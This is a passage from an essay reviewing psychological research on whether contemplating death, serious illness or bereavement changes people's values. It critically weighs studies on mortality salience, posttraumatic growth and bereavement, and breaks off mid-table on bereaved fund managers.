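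The fourth question, about how the family would react, also brings family to mind just before the measurement, and the norm experiments suggested that a reminder of death strengthens whichever standard a person has in mind. Terror management theorists can therefore explain the same behaviour without appealing to insight. *An Appreciative View of the Brighter Side of Terror Management Processes* (2015) treats love, parenthood and charity as ways of managing the fear of death, and cites a fall in divorce rates in the counties around Oklahoma City after the 1995 bombing. On this account, a person might turn to her family to manage that fear, just as another might turn to her country. So we cannot tell from the direction of a change, even one that most of us would welcome, whether fear or reflection produced it.

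### Six days of writing

Lykins, Segerstrom and colleagues (2007), in *Goal shifts following reminders of mortality*, studied both how long and how people think about death. It is easier to avoid an unpleasant thought for five minutes than every day for a week. The researchers had participants write about death or dental pain on six consecutive days, and those who wrote about death moved towards intrinsic goals and away from extrinsic ones.

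They also found that people who had felt in greater danger of dying reported more of the changes that trauma survivors describe. According to *Death Concerns, Benefit-Finding, and Well-Being During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, these people were recalling an earthquake. In a further study, the result depended on the combination of people's initial goals, how long they thought about death and how they thought about it. That is plausible, but it makes it hard to predict how six days of such thought would affect any particular person.

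Prentice, Kasser and Sheldon (2018), in *Openness to experience predicts intrinsic value shifts after deliberating one's own death*, asked whose values change after such deliberation. They thought it might depend on openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity and a readiness to explore unfamiliar ideas. (This trait is different from openness to change on Schwartz's circle, which is a set of values.) They reasoned that open people would explore the thought of death, while others would shut it out.

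In Prentice and colleagues' first study, 30 students wrote for six days. Nine did the death reflection exercise, 13 the standard death task and eight the dental task. Two days later, highly open students in both death groups put more weight on intrinsic goals than highly open students in the dental group, though the differences fell just short of statistical significance. Among students low in openness, the groups didn't differ. The researchers had not planned this analysis. Another ten students had dropped out, and the final data did not include their groups, so nobody can check whether the death tasks caused more people to leave.

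The standard mortality salience task worked about as well as imagining one's own death in a burning building. This counts somewhat against the idea that imagining a vivid, personal death makes the difference, and suggests that repetition may matter more. But the groups, of nine and 13 people, were too small to settle the question.

A second study of 56 students tested the idea properly, using only the standard death task and the dental task. It measured values beforehand and again 2 and 12 days after the writing ended. The prediction was that openness would become more closely tied to intrinsic priorities over time in the death group but not in the dental group. Statisticians call this a three-way interaction between time, openness and writing topic.

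Prentice and colleagues found a significant interaction (p = .009) using a model that left out every simpler effect, such as the effect of time alone. Leaving them out assumes that they are all exactly zero, and the researchers acknowledge that this choice is disputable. When they put the simpler effects back in, the interaction was no longer significant (p = .11). At the final measurement, openness predicted more intrinsic priorities in the death group but not in the dental group. That comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't account for people's initial priorities.

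In the full model, writing about death and writing about dental pain differed in effect by only about 0.02 points on the difference score for someone of average openness. So even if the effect on open people is real, we shouldn't expect a week of thinking about death to make an ordinary person give her family higher priority. If only open people change, the others may have failed to reflect, or they may have reflected and found that they already had the values they wanted.

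### Attempts to repeat death reflection

No one appears to have published a preregistered replication of death reflection or of the six-day writing studies. In a master's thesis at Colorado State University, *An antidote to fear*, Canning (2020) tried to replicate the contrast between death reflection and the standard task with a larger sample and found no significant effects. One null result in a thesis doesn't refute the original studies, but they had few participants and relied on interaction effects, which take much larger samples to detect than simple differences do. The standard task, which was the comparison in the third raffle study, has also failed in large replications.

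Fitzpatrick (2024) extended the exercise over several weeks in a doctoral thesis partly supervised by Cozzolino, *Exploring the Potential Psychological Benefits of a Death Reflection Manipulation-Based Intervention*. The effects on well-being and attitudes to death were modest at best. Fitzpatrick didn't measure values, so the thesis can't show whether a longer exercise would change them.

Death reflection is more likely than the brief task to produce considered answers, because it asks people to think about their own death at length. The evidence that it changes what they want is weak, so someone who has just done the exercise should probably not make a major decision, such as leaving a job, based on it.

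### How much time is left

Perhaps thinking about death matters less than thinking about how much time is left. The psychologist Laura Carstensen proposed in 1992 that people's goals depend on their time horizon, the amount of future they expect to have. Her socioemotional selectivity theory starts from the fact that some activities bring benefits later and others bring them at once. Meeting strangers, training for a profession and exploring a new city are often tiring or dull at the time, and their rewards depend on having a future in which to use what one has gained. By contrast, an evening with an old friend is worth having even if no more will follow.

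The theory therefore predicts that people who expect a long future will explore, while people who expect a short one will favour what is emotionally meaningful now. *Perceptions of the Future and Health Behavior in Adulthood* describes adults who see an open future as looking for new partners and connections, and those who see a limited one as concentrating on the people they are close to. The theory explains why old people have smaller social circles than young people without assuming that the old are wiser or more afraid.

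Older people usually have less time left, so testing the theory means finding young people who also have little time left. Carstensen and Fredrickson (1998), in *Influence of HIV Status and Age on Cognitive Representations of Others*, asked people to sort cards describing possible companions by how similar they seemed. Older people relied more on how they would feel with each companion. They then gave the task to young gay men of similar ages, some without HIV, some with HIV but no symptoms, and some with symptoms. The closer the men were to the end of life, the more they sorted like older people.

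This is good evidence against age as the sole cause, but weaker evidence that having less time left is the cause. Men with symptoms were also ill, and a sick man has practical reasons to care whether a visitor is kind. Sorting cards by emotional tone also differs from choosing to spend less time at work.

Public events can remind people that life may be short while most of them are still healthy. Helene Fung and Carstensen reported in 2006 that people in Hong Kong moved towards emotionally meaningful goals around the September 11 attacks and the SARS epidemic. Such events also frighten people, so they don't isolate the effect of expecting less time either.

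In *Time's scarcity promotes emotional savoring*, Kurtz describes her 2008 study of college seniors, in which a sense that time was running out led them to savour their last few weeks on campus more. If endings like graduation, which have nothing to do with death, produce the same shift as a diagnosis, then the shift requires neither fear of death nor any special wisdom that comes from facing it.

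### Imagining a death at seventy-five

In 2009, Cozzolino and other colleagues combined the two lines of research. According to Blackie and colleagues, participants did a version of the standard task in which they imagined dying as a healthy 75-year-old. Afterwards they were less greedy and cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish, but both do better if neither is selfish than if both are. As in the earlier raffle studies, the fall in greed appeared among people with extrinsic values.

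These results seem to support the time-horizon explanation, but most students are about fifty years away from being 75, so the exercise hardly gave them a short future. If it changed their behaviour, the cause must have been the thought that their time is limited at all, which is true of everyone and which they already knew. The change would then be more like correcting an oversight than adjusting to bad news. The experiments need replicating before anyone draws strong conclusions from them.

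Kelley and Schmeichel found that reminders of death made people more patient with money, which does not fit the idea that such reminders shorten the time horizon. According to PsyPost, they suggested that thoughts of death may increase the value of the future. Since the finding did not replicate, the safer conclusion is that brief reminders don't make people act as if their future had shrunk. This is reasonable, because a reminder doesn't change how long they have left to live.

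### Recent tests of the theory

Recent research supports parts of socioemotional selectivity theory, but its central mechanism is less well supported than the theory's popularity suggests. Jiang, Fung and colleagues (2016), in *Limited Time Perspective Increases the Value of Calm*, combined a survey, repeated reports from daily life and an experiment. In the survey, people who saw their time as more limited had a stronger wish for calm and other quiet, pleasant feelings. The same wish to feel calm could lead to very different decisions. One convalescent might look for calm at the family dinner table and another by avoiding it.

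Fung and Fung (2024), in *Emotionally Meaningful Goals in Late Adulthood*, reviewed the studies published since 1992 and found that researchers had measured the theory's key phrase, "emotionally meaningful goals", in various ways. Most often they took it to mean preferring positive things to negative ones, and in other studies preferring emotional closeness. These preferences can conflict. Sitting with a dying parent is meaningful and close, but seldom pleasant. A study showing that older people look longer at smiling faces therefore gives little support to the claim that a shortened future makes people put family first.

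A shorter future also doesn't always show up in what people think about. Chen, Growney and Carstensen (2023), in *Thinking About Time Influences Emotional Experience Differently in Older and Younger Adults*, questioned 190 people aged 18 to 94 five times a day for a week. Contrary to the theory, older people were no more focused on the present than younger ones. Chu, Matteson and Carstensen (2023), in *Future Preoccupation and Well-Being*, note that studies using the standard time-horizon questionnaire have had mixed results on whether a shorter horizon goes with greater well-being. *The influence of age on emotion-regulatory strategies, emotional work demands* found only partial and indirect support for the theory in workplace research, because researchers had usually compared age groups and inferred the role of time without measuring it.

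How long people expect to live very likely influences their preferences, since it is sensible to plan differently for one year than for thirty. It is still unclear how much of the change in gravely ill people's preferences comes from this shortened future and how much from pain, dependence, fear or grief.

### Months or decades

If a short horizon does explain a shift in someone's preferences, whether the new ranking is right depends on whether they really have that little time left. Suppose the partnership would give the lawyer one unit less of whatever she cares about than the job with shorter hours in each of the first four years, and half a unit more in every year after that. With the same values in each case, she would lose 2 units by taking the partnership if she had two years to live, break even if she had twelve, and gain 9 if she had thirty.

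A patient with months to live has good reason to follow the new ranking, even if it contradicts everything she chose before, because her earlier choices assumed a future she no longer has. But if the lawyer's cardiologist tells her that the damage is minor and that she can expect another thirty years, she no longer has reason to follow a preference based on having two. Nor does that preference show how she should have lived at forty, when she did have decades ahead. One objection to taking career advice from the dying rests on the same point.

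However, she may also have been wrong at forty about how long she had left to live. If the heart attack corrected that assumption, the answer she gave in the hospital remains the better evidence of what she valued, even if she recovers completely. But she may overcorrect out of fear and plan for two years when her prognosis is thirty.

Some of the time limits that matter to the lawyer don't depend on how long she lives. If her elder child is ten, that child will probably leave home in about eight years. Kurtz's students had most of their lives ahead of them but only weeks of college left, and they were not mistaken to treat those weeks as scarce. A long life contains many short periods that cannot be repeated, so a person with decades to live might still be right to put her children first this year and her career first later.

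While she is still in hospital, her husband could ask her what she would want if she had two years left and what she would want if she had thirty. If her answers differ, much of the shift depends on how long she expects to live, and her plans should change when that expectation does. If she puts the family first both times, a shortened future is not the reason, although a week after a heart attack she may find thirty years hard to imagine.

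## Changes in values after serious illness

Many people who have had cancer say that they now care less about status and possessions and more about their relationships, their health and the present. These patients had a disease that could have killed them and months to think about it, unlike students who imagine a burning building in an experiment. Researchers usually met them only after they had fallen ill, so most of what we know about their earlier values comes from their memories.

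### What patients say has changed

Flecther and Hauken (2025), in *Life gives you a lemon, you make lemonade*, interviewed 12 Norwegian men aged 23 to 39, on average more than six years after their cancer treatment. The men described valuing time with close family and friends more, and letting superficial relationships go. One recalled that he used to judge things by possessions and career, and said that "now values are measured more by those fine moments". Another, who had hoped to become a professional footballer, had found a new passion in snowboarding. One man said his life had not changed much, so he had not really had to change his identity.

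Many of these men could no longer work full-time or finish their education. A career may have lost some of its appeal because it was now out of reach, which would make the new priorities adaptive preferences. The men had also grown older, and many men without cancer come to care more about family in their thirties. Flecther and Hauken attribute the change to ageing as well as treatment.

Hauri-Opazo, Burgos-Mansilla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Treatment*, held focus groups with 20 women in southern Chile who had survived breast cancer. These women too spoke of living day by day, but some had turned from other people's needs to their own. One woman, who now wanted to put herself first, said, "Up until then it had always been others first, and then me." Another used to be too embarrassed to go out alone, and now walks along the waterfront taking pictures of herself. On Schwartz's circle,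 this looks like less conformity, perhaps less benevolence, and more self-direction. Some of the Chinese patients in *Listening to voices from multiple sources* (2023), an analysis of texts about living with breast cancer, also planned to live for themselves.

The Norwegian and Chilean accounts are compatible if illness turns people towards whatever they had been neglecting. A lawyer who had neglected her children would turn to them, while a woman who had spent thirty years looking after hers might join a rowing club. In that case the new priority is better evidence of what a person had neglected than of what matters most. This explanation would also fit the raffle studies, in which the least materialistic students took slightly more tickets after reflecting on death. But it is a guess based on 32 people in two countries, and it would be hard to refute because almost everyone has neglected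 something.

The people in these studies may not be typical either. Fletcher and Hauken recruited participants through cancer charities, and all the Chilean women took part in community activities organised with the hospital's breast unit. Someone whose priorities stayed the same after cancer might see little reason to volunteer for an interview about how it had changed her.

Interviewers also tend to ask about positive changes. *Post-traumatic growth after cancer* (Menger, Mohammed Halim and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28 studies in which patients described positive changes in their own words, and 15 of the research teams had set out to study only positive experiences. One team asked, "Has anything positive come from you having had breast cancer?", which is hard to answer no to. A French team asked more fairly, giving patients the option of saying that nothing had really changed. Patients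 described better relationships in 26 of the 28 studies, but that is less impressive when so many researchers were looking for improvements.

Prompting may greatly affect how many people report positive change. In the Chinese texts, about 24 per cent of the women described positive psychological growth. *Posttraumatic Growth as Positive Personality Change* (Jayawickreme and Blackie, 2014) cites studies in which 58 to 83 per cent of survivors of various crises reported a positive change in at least one part of life. The women differed from those survivors in many ways, so prompting may not explain the whole gap.

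### Ill people compared with healthy people

Instead of asking patients how they have changed, researchers can compare their present values with those of healthy people. Carreno and Eisenbeck (2022), in *Existential Insights in Cancer*, describe a group of terminally ill people who rated benevolence, universalism and self-direction highest, and power, achievement and stimulation lowest. Schwartz found that people in most countries also put those three values at the top, and power and stimulation at the bottom, so only the low rating for achievement sets this group apart.

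A direct comparison is more informative. Carreno and Eisenbeck report that cancer patients rated benevolence higher than healthy people did, and rated self-enhancement values such as power and achievement lower. This matches what many patients say about themselves. However, the difference doesn't show that illness changed the patients' values. Cancer is more common in old age, and older people may have cared less about getting ahead for years before they fell ill. Patients who agree to fill in a researcher's questionnaire while gravely ill may also have been unusually generous to begin with. Even if researchers match the groups for age and sex, they can't match them for earlier values that nobody recorded.

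Carreno and Eisenbeck cite work by Greszta and Siemińska in which cancer patients rated their current values and, from memory, their values before diagnosis. The patients rated religious morality, family security and delayed gratification higher after diagnosis, and immediate gratification and competence lower. The remembered ratings could reflect what patients now think they used to be like.

In another study that Carreno and Eisenbeck describe, about half of the patients shifted their priorities from one area of life to another, particularly toward family and health. The shift helped patients adjust only if they had left an area that was going badly for one that was going better. We would expect this from people making the best of what was left to them, and it gives no reason to think that they had discovered what they wanted all along.

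Survivors of near-death experiences, whose accounts inspired the death reflection exercise, often describe a stronger version of the same change. But they, too, compare themselves with how they remember being, or researchers compare them with people who never had the experience. Researchers can't arrange to measure a person's values shortly before an accident or a cardiac arrest.

It is also hard to choose a comparison group for people who remember reviewing their lives while their hearts were stopped. They differ from healthy people both in having had that experience and in having nearly died. A better comparison would be with patients whose hearts also stopped but who remember nothing. This would help separate the effect of the experience from the effect of the danger, though it still wouldn't show what either group valued beforehand.

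### How researchers measure growth

Psychologists use the term "posttraumatic growth" for the improvements that people describe after a crisis. Tedeschi and Calhoun (2004), in *Posttraumatic Growth*, define it as positive change that results from struggling with a highly challenging crisis. Such changes include new priorities, closer relationships and a greater appreciation of life. They attribute growth to the effort to rebuild beliefs about the world that the crisis has shaken, rather than to the crisis itself.

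Most researchers measure growth with the Posttraumatic Growth Inventory, which Tedeschi and Calhoun published in 1996. It has 21 statements, such as "I have a stronger religious faith", and one is about changed priorities. People rate how much the crisis changed them in each way, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (to a very great degree). All the statements describe improvements, so a patient who has become more bitter or more selfish has nowhere to record it.

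Each rating is hard to give. Jayawickreme and Blackie explain that a person has to assess where she stands now, recall where she stood before the crisis, compare the two, judge the size of the difference, and then decide how much of it the crisis caused. Suppose the lawyer would have rated the importance of family at 8 out of 10 before her heart attack, and rates it at 8 now. If she remembers her old rating as 5, she will report that the heart attack changed her a great deal, even though her rating is the same. If her rating rose from 5 to 8 but she remembers the old one as 8, she will report no change.

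People's memories of how much they have changed are not very accurate. Jayawickreme and Blackie describe a study that followed 290 students through four years of college and then asked them how much their personalities had changed. The changes students reported had a correlation of only about .2 with the changes researchers had measured.

Patients also know what kind of story people expect of them. In a critique of research on positive thinking and cancer, Coyne and Tennen (2010) suggest that such claims are popular because they seem to give scientific support to strongly held cultural beliefs. *Positive and negative psychosocial impacts on cancer survivors* (2023) lists following a cultural script as one possible source of perceived growth, along with ways of coping and changes in how people tell their life stories. A patient can follow such a script sincerely. She has heard many times that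 cancer teaches people what matters, so that explanation comes easily to mind when she feels grateful to be home with her family.

Reflecting on an illness does not clearly make patients' reports of how they have changed more reliable. According to *Post-Traumatic Growth in Adult Cancer Survivors* (2025), a research review, patients who deliberately think through what their illness means report more growth, while those troubled by repetitive, unwanted thoughts report less. The deliberate thinkers may have changed more, or they may have had more practice at describing change.

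A patient who is wrong about how she has changed may still be right about what she wants now. She does not need to remember her old priorities to know that she would rather be at home this evening. Memory errors weaken the evidential reading most, because it depends on what she valued before she fell ill. The authority reading can rely on her present values, but then her account of having been transformed adds little.

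### Measurements before and after

To check whether reported growth corresponds to change, researchers have to measure people more than once and compare the measured change with the growth they report. In *Does self-reported posttraumatic growth reflect genuine positive change?*, Frazier, Tennen and colleagues (2009) surveyed a large group of students twice, two months apart, and 122 of them went through a traumatic event in between. These students' scores on the growth inventory were mostly unrelated to measured changes in the same areas of their lives. Students who reported more growth had also become more distressed, while those whose measured scores improved had become less distressed.

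In *Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth*, Boals, Bedford and Callahan (2019) repeated the design with 64 students and again found no significant relation between reported growth and measured change. They also asked the students at the end of the semester how they had been doing at its start. These recollections correlated at .59 with the students' answers from about three months earlier. The students remembered one semester fairly well, but cancer survivors often have to recall their lives from several years ago.

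The change students perceived when they compared their present state with their remembered one correlated at .67 with the measured change. Boals and colleagues take this as a sign that people perceive such change accurately. But part of the correlation is automatic, because both figures use the same final score. A student who gave unusually cheerful answers in the final assessment would seem to have improved on both measures.

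Neither study provides much evidence about illness. Only two of Boals and colleagues' 64 students had a life-threatening illness or injury, while others had been through car accidents, natural disasters or assaults. The best-known test with patients is Ransom's 2005 doctoral dissertation, *Temporal Comparisons and the Perception of Posttraumatic Growth*. Before and after radiotherapy, Ransom asked 88 people with early breast or prostate cancer about their positive attributes and sense of personal meaning. At the second session, the patients also tried to reproduce their first answers.

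Patients' reported growth had a correlation of .27 with perceived change, the difference between their present answers and the ones they remembered giving. Its correlation with actual change was only .12 and not statistically significant. Reported growth was therefore slightly more closely related to the change patients remembered than to the change that had occurred. However, the difference between the two correlations is small for a sample of 88, and even the larger correlation accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in reported growth.

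The patients' ratings of their positive attributes rose, but they remembered their earlier ratings as higher than they had been, so they underestimated the improvement. Their sense of personal meaning did not change. The underestimate was unexpected because Ransom had drawn on a theory that people belittle their past selves to feel that they have improved. If people also remember their earlier values as closer to their present ones than they were, the lawyer could sincerely say that family had always come first when it had only just become her top priority. Her husband would then be wrong to treat that remark as evidence about what she valued at forty.

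In 2008 Ransom, Sheldon and Jacobsen published the article *Actual change and inaccurate recall contribute to posttraumatic growth following radiotherapy*. Boals and colleagues list it among studies in which reported growth was unrelated to actual change, which is hard to reconcile with its title. The evidence against patients' reports may therefore be less one-sided than critics suggest.

A French study of a harsher treatment found more decline than growth. Corman, Rubio and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective measures of post-traumatic growth reflect different processes*, followed patients with blood diseases, many of them leukaemia, who received stem-cell transplants. Five months later, patients reported moderate growth on the inventory, including in how they related to others. But their scores for positive orientation towards others, on a separate scale from a values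 questionnaire, had fallen from 5.81 to 5.35. Across all the measures together, scores had clearly risen for 5.6 per cent of patients and clearly fallen for 40.8 per cent.

This doesn't show that the transplant made people care less about others. Corman and colleagues call their first measurement a baseline from before the transplant, but patients completed that questionnaire in hospital in the week after the procedure. They may have felt unusually warm towards other people that week, with relatives and nurses around them, and then gone back to normal. The lawyer drifted back towards work in a similar way. Also, of the 187 patients who completed the first questionnaire, only 91 completed the last, and 30 had died.

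In *Testing the Validity of Self-Reported Posttraumatic Growth in Young Adult Cancer Survivors*, Park and Sinnott (2018) assessed 83 survivors twice, a year apart. The survivors' reported growth was related to changes in spirituality over that year, but not to changes in optimism or social support. However, they had been diagnosed almost four years before the study began, on average. Someone whose priorities changed in the month after her diagnosis and then stayed the same would report a lot of growth but show no change during the study, so this is a weak test of whether her report was true.

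| Study | People | When researchers first measured them | Correlation of reported growth with measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frazier and colleagues | 122 students | Before the trauma | .22 on a matching questionnaire |
| Boals and colleagues | 64 students | Before the trauma | −.22, not significant |
| Ransom | 88 cancer patients | After diagnosis, before radiotherapy | .12, not significant |
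| Corman and colleagues | Transplant patients, 91 at follow-up | In hospital, just after the transplant | .25 |
| Park and Sinnott | 83 cancer survivors | Nearly four years after diagnosis | None, except for spirituality |

None of the studies of patients began before the diagnosis. If learning that they have cancer changes people, the change had already happened by the first measurement. So these studies give good reason to distrust people's accounts of how much they have grown, but they don't show whether serious illness changes values.

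### Growth reports as a way of coping

Reported growth may reflect coping more than actual change. In Boals and colleagues' study, students who reported more growth had become more distressed and were more inclined to cope by avoidance. This need not mean that believing they have grown harms them. Boals and colleagues point out that a badly shaken person might comfort herself by deciding that she has grown, and still be more distressed than someone who was hardly shaken.

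If the belief that one has grown through illness is a defence against the fear of death, reminders of death should affect it. Luszczynska, Bukowska-Durawa and Knoll, in a conference abstract in *Oral and Posters, June 8*, report three randomised studies of 80 people with HIV, 164 breast cancer survivors, and 50 relatives caring for someone with Huntington's disease. In all three, participants reminded of death reported less growth than the control groups. Luszczynska and colleagues see this as a sign that growth reports are defensive. But terror management theory usually predicts that frightened people will hold on to a comforting belief more tightly, so an increase would have fitted better. Perhaps the reminder made the belief harder to maintain. Effects of such reminders have often failed to replicate, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on this one.

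### What happens after other life events

Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann (2018), in *Does Growth Require Suffering?*, pooled 122 longitudinal studies with 98,436 participants. In studies that began before the event, self-esteem, relationships and people's sense of mastery over their lives tended to improve after both happy and unhappy events. Meaning and spirituality did not. But in most studies with a control group, people who had been through the event did not change significantly more than people who had not.

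Much of the change that survivors attribute to a crisis may therefore have happened anyway. A man who gets cancer at 28 and feels closer to his parents at 34 could easily credit the cancer. These studies also measured well-being rather than values. A patient's relationships may improve because her sister has started to visit every week, even if she values her sister no more than before.

Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, pooled 35 studies of values themselves, but none of the studies was about illness or bereavement. The events were mostly things like going to university, emigrating, having a baby or living through an economic crisis. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

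| Group of values | All events | Passage of time |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Conservation | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Openness to change | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Studies that followed people over time without any particular event found effects about as large as the other studies did. They seem to be included in the "all events" average, since the sample counts add up only if they are. So the figures give no reason to think that a major event changes values more than a few ordinary years do.

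The meaning of the figures is also unclear. Pop and David did not predict a direction, and the average effect was positive for all four groups of values. If people's priorities had changed in the usual way, concern for others should have risen while concern for their own success fell. Either people rated everything as more important the second time, or the calculation recorded the size of each change and ignored its direction. In the second case, even random fluctuations would produce a positive average.

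War and terrorist attacks come closest to mortal danger, and they had the largest effect, 0.94 on conservation values such as security and tradition. That estimate rests on three samples, and Pop and David's table seems to misreport its standard error as 5.847. They attribute that figure to small samples and mixed age groups, but the same number appears as the test statistic, and the variance they report implies a standard error of about 0.16. Even if we accept the effect, turning to security and tradition after an attack is different from what the Norwegian men or the Chilean women did after cancer.

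To find out whether illness changes values, researchers would need to measure people's values before and after a diagnosis, and compare them with similar people who stayed well. No one appears to have published such a study using a standard values questionnaire. *Positive and negative psychosocial impacts on cancer survivors* describes enrolling people before they have cancer as impractical, and instead reports survivors' answers about "before" and "now", given side by side an average of 4.7 years after diagnosis. Researchers could also recruit women who are waiting for a biopsy, but most will turn out not to have cancer, and all of them are already frightened when the study begins.

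A general survey that asks the same people about their values every year would avoid these problems. If one in 200 members were diagnosed with cancer each year, a survey of 10,000 people would gain about 50 patients a year whose values were recorded while they were well. The remaining members would show how much values change without cancer. Researchers would still have to allow for the sickest patients dropping out.

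### How long new priorities last and whether people act on them

Patients' accounts of what they gained from illness are often stable. Jayawickreme and Blackie describe a study of heart attack patients whose reports of benefits stayed much the same from seven weeks to eight years after the attack. This shows only that people go on giving the same account, not that the changes they describe last. A patient could keep saying for eight years that the heart attack taught her to put family first, even if she went back to working every evening after the first year.

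Nobody knows how long changes in the values themselves last. Corman and colleagues' study ended after five months, and Pop and David call for follow-up studies to find out when values return to their old order. This matters to someone deciding whether to resign from her job, because researchers can't yet tell her whether the change will last ten years or only until the summer.

There is even less evidence about behaviour. Menger and colleagues found that patients often mentioned healthier habits, but relied on the patients' own reports. The psychologist Stevan Hobfoll and colleagues have argued that growth is real only when people act on it, and that finding meaning in the crisis is not enough. Their argument is a useful corrective to the questionnaires. If the lawyer says that family comes first but over several years spends no more time with her family than before, her husband would have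 some reason to doubt her.

Behaviour can also mislead. One of the Chilean women cut her working week from five days to three because her arms still hurt, but someone who looked only at her timetable might conclude that work now mattered less to her. Another said that nobody wants to employ a person with cancer, so her lack of a job doesn't show whether she wants one. The lawyer might want shorter hours just as sincerely but be unable to afford them.

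Records from before an illness are better evidence of what a particular person valued then than that person's memory. If the lawyer's old messages and diaries show that she complained for years about missing bedtimes, they support her husband's view that family mattered more to her than her choices suggested. If she wrote with excitement about her cases and seldom about home, her values have probably changed, and she is more likely to be misremembering when she says family always came first.

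## Changes in values after bereavement

Suppose the lawyer's husband has the heart attack instead, and dies. Six months later she leaves the partnership for a job with shorter hours. She may rank work and family exactly as she did when she was married, although her friends say the death has shown her what matters. She may have worked late then only because he was at home, and now she has to do the school run they used to share. Another widow with the same values might take on more work because the household has lost a salary.

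Unlike a seriously ill person, who usually still has the people she cares about, a bereaved person has lost someone, and many of her preferences were about him. She may stop going to concerts because he was the one who loved them, or sell a house that is too big for one. If she nursed him, she now has free evenings, and she may also have his elderly mother to look after. Her choices can change for any of these reasons even if her values don't. Grief can also make things she will want again later seem pointless.

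It would help to know what the lawyer used to say she would do if her husband died. Couples sometimes discuss this when they make wills or buy life insurance. If she told him years ago that she would cut her hours, she is now carrying out an old plan. If she said she would work more, either her values have changed or she was bad at imagining widowhood.

*Values After Loss*, an advice page from the charity The Loss Foundation, suggests that grieving people's values may change, or that values they already held may become clearer. A change in values fits the authority reading, and clearer values fit the evidential one. Both are plausible, but researchers can't tell which has happened without knowing what people valued before the death.

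### Personality before and after a partner's death

It is easier to question people before a bereavement than before a cancer diagnosis, because many deaths are expected. Researchers in Rochester, New York, gave a personality questionnaire to 31 people whose spouses had lung cancer, on average eight months after the diagnosis. They gave it again 18 months later, about seven months after the spouse's death. They compared the bereaved with 93 people of similar age, sex and education from the same community who stayed married throughout.

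The bereaved group became more sociable, considerate and dependable, each by about half a standard deviation. Their score on a combined measure of how they related to other people rose by 0.67 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.33 to 1.01. They did not become less quarrelsome. The married group's averages hardly changed.

The researchers also found that 87 per cent of the bereaved and 55 per cent of the married had changed on at least one of 13 traits by more than measurement error should explain. Nothing in particular had happened to the married group, but each trait had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. With 13 independent chances, about half of a group in which nobody changed would be counted as changed. The gap between the two groups is therefore more informative than the 87 per cent.

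These are traits, not values. The questionnaire asks people what they are usually like, and a widow may see more of her friends because the house is empty, not because she cares more about friendship. Someone nursing a dying husband also has little time for friends, so part of the rise could be a return to normal. The two groups had similar broad personality traits at the start, which is some evidence against this. But the researchers had no comparison group of people whose partners survived cancer, so they couldn't separate the effect of the death from that of the diagnosis or the months of nursing.

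*Does personality change following spousal bereavement?* (2018), however, examined two larger samples, of 9,944 and 535 people, and found little evidence that bereaved people's average traits changed differently from other people's. The Rochester researchers had argued that earlier studies missed changes because they mixed deaths from illness, accident, suicide and murder. They may be right, since nursing a partner through a terminal illness is a distinctive experience. But a sample of 31 can easily exaggerate an effect, so the larger samples are a better guide to how widowhood usually affects personality. The average could still stay the same if some people turned towards others and some withdrew.

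### Religion and material goals

Researchers have also studied religious activity, which is closer to people's values. *A family member's death increases religious activity* used a representative German survey that tracks the same people over time. Religious activity rose temporarily after a death in the family, and it rose more after the death of a partner than of a parent. In the paper, this is interpreted as a way of coping. A widower who goes to church every week for a year and then stops has probably found comfort there when he needed it, and we would be wrong to rearrange his life around a new faith.

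In *Losing or choosing faith*, Wilkinson (2018) found that young Americans whose mothers had died attended services less but considered religion more important in their lives. Perhaps their mothers had gotten the family to church. A researcher who measured only attendance would have concluded that the loss made them less religious.

In *The Role of Religion in Moderating the Impact of Life Events*, Hui, Chan and colleagues asked 1,259 people aged 18 to 22 in Hong Kong and Macau whether, in the past year, they or someone close to them had been seriously ill or injured, or someone close to them had died. About 40 per cent said yes. Some months later, the participants rated how much they wanted things like a car or property, a promotion and a high standard of living. Those who had reported such an event were no less materialistic than the rest.

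Christians who had been through one of these events were less materialistic than those who had not (p = .04). Hui and colleagues argue that this supports terror management theory because religious communities value wealth less than secular society does. However, they had also predicted that non-believers would become more materialistic, which didn't happen. Christians were less materialistic overall in every analysis, but when the researchers separated people's own illnesses from what had happened to others, the events no longer had a clearly different effect on Christians and non-believers. They measured the goals only once, so the Christians may have differed before the events. One of the four "material" goals was leisure and having fun with friends, which a grieving person might want less of for reasons unrelated to money.

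### The missing studies of values

*The role of life events in the transition of personality and values*, a University of Hong Kong project funded in 2015, was designed to study directly whether events such as bereavement change people's values. The researchers planned to survey the same people seven times and relate ten personal values to more than 20 life events, with bereavement as one of the two main ones. The university lists the project as completed, but no result on bereavement and values appears to have been published. *Bereavement hits harder on those who believe in fate*, a related paper by Hui, Cheung and colleagues, including members of the project team, followed 2,077 people through six surveys, but its outcomes were depression, anxiety and stress. Little can be concluded from the missing result, since the team may have found no effect on values, or nobody may have written it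 up.

Other research doesn't fill this gap. The studies that Pop and David pooled did not cover bereavement. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, a review of studies that measured adults' values on Schwartz's circle at least twice, found only 19 publications in total.

A study of how bereavement changes values would need a comparison group, because values also change without a death. Smallenbroek and Stanciu, in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, followed 10,860 people over 11 years and found that their values kept changing until late in life. They also describe long-term German studies in which people came to care less about success and power as they aged, and more about other people, security and tradition. A widow of 62 who says she cares less about her career than she did at 55 might have said the same if her husband were still alive. A survey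 as large as the Dutch one must include many people who lost a partner or parent between rounds, so researchers could probably compare them with the other participants.

So far, the claim that losing a loved one makes people put family before money rests mainly on what bereaved people say afterwards. Their accounts have the same weakness as patients' reports of growth, which often don't match measured change.

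### Fund managers and chief executives

Some of the best evidence about what bereaved people do comes from finance, where records of decisions go back years before a death. In *Life is Too Short?*, Liu, Sulaeman and colleagues used public records to identify American fund managers and chief executives who lost a parent while in the job. They compared the 304 funds and 295 large companies these people ran with similar ones whose managers were about the same age.

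The table shows some of the changes. Tracking error measures how far a fund's daily returns differ from those of similar funds, so a low figure means the manager is investing much like their peers. The company figures compare the year before the death with the year after.

| Measure | Bereaved, before | Bereaved, after | Comparison, before | Comparison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 5.98% | 5.26% | 5.66% | 5.64% |
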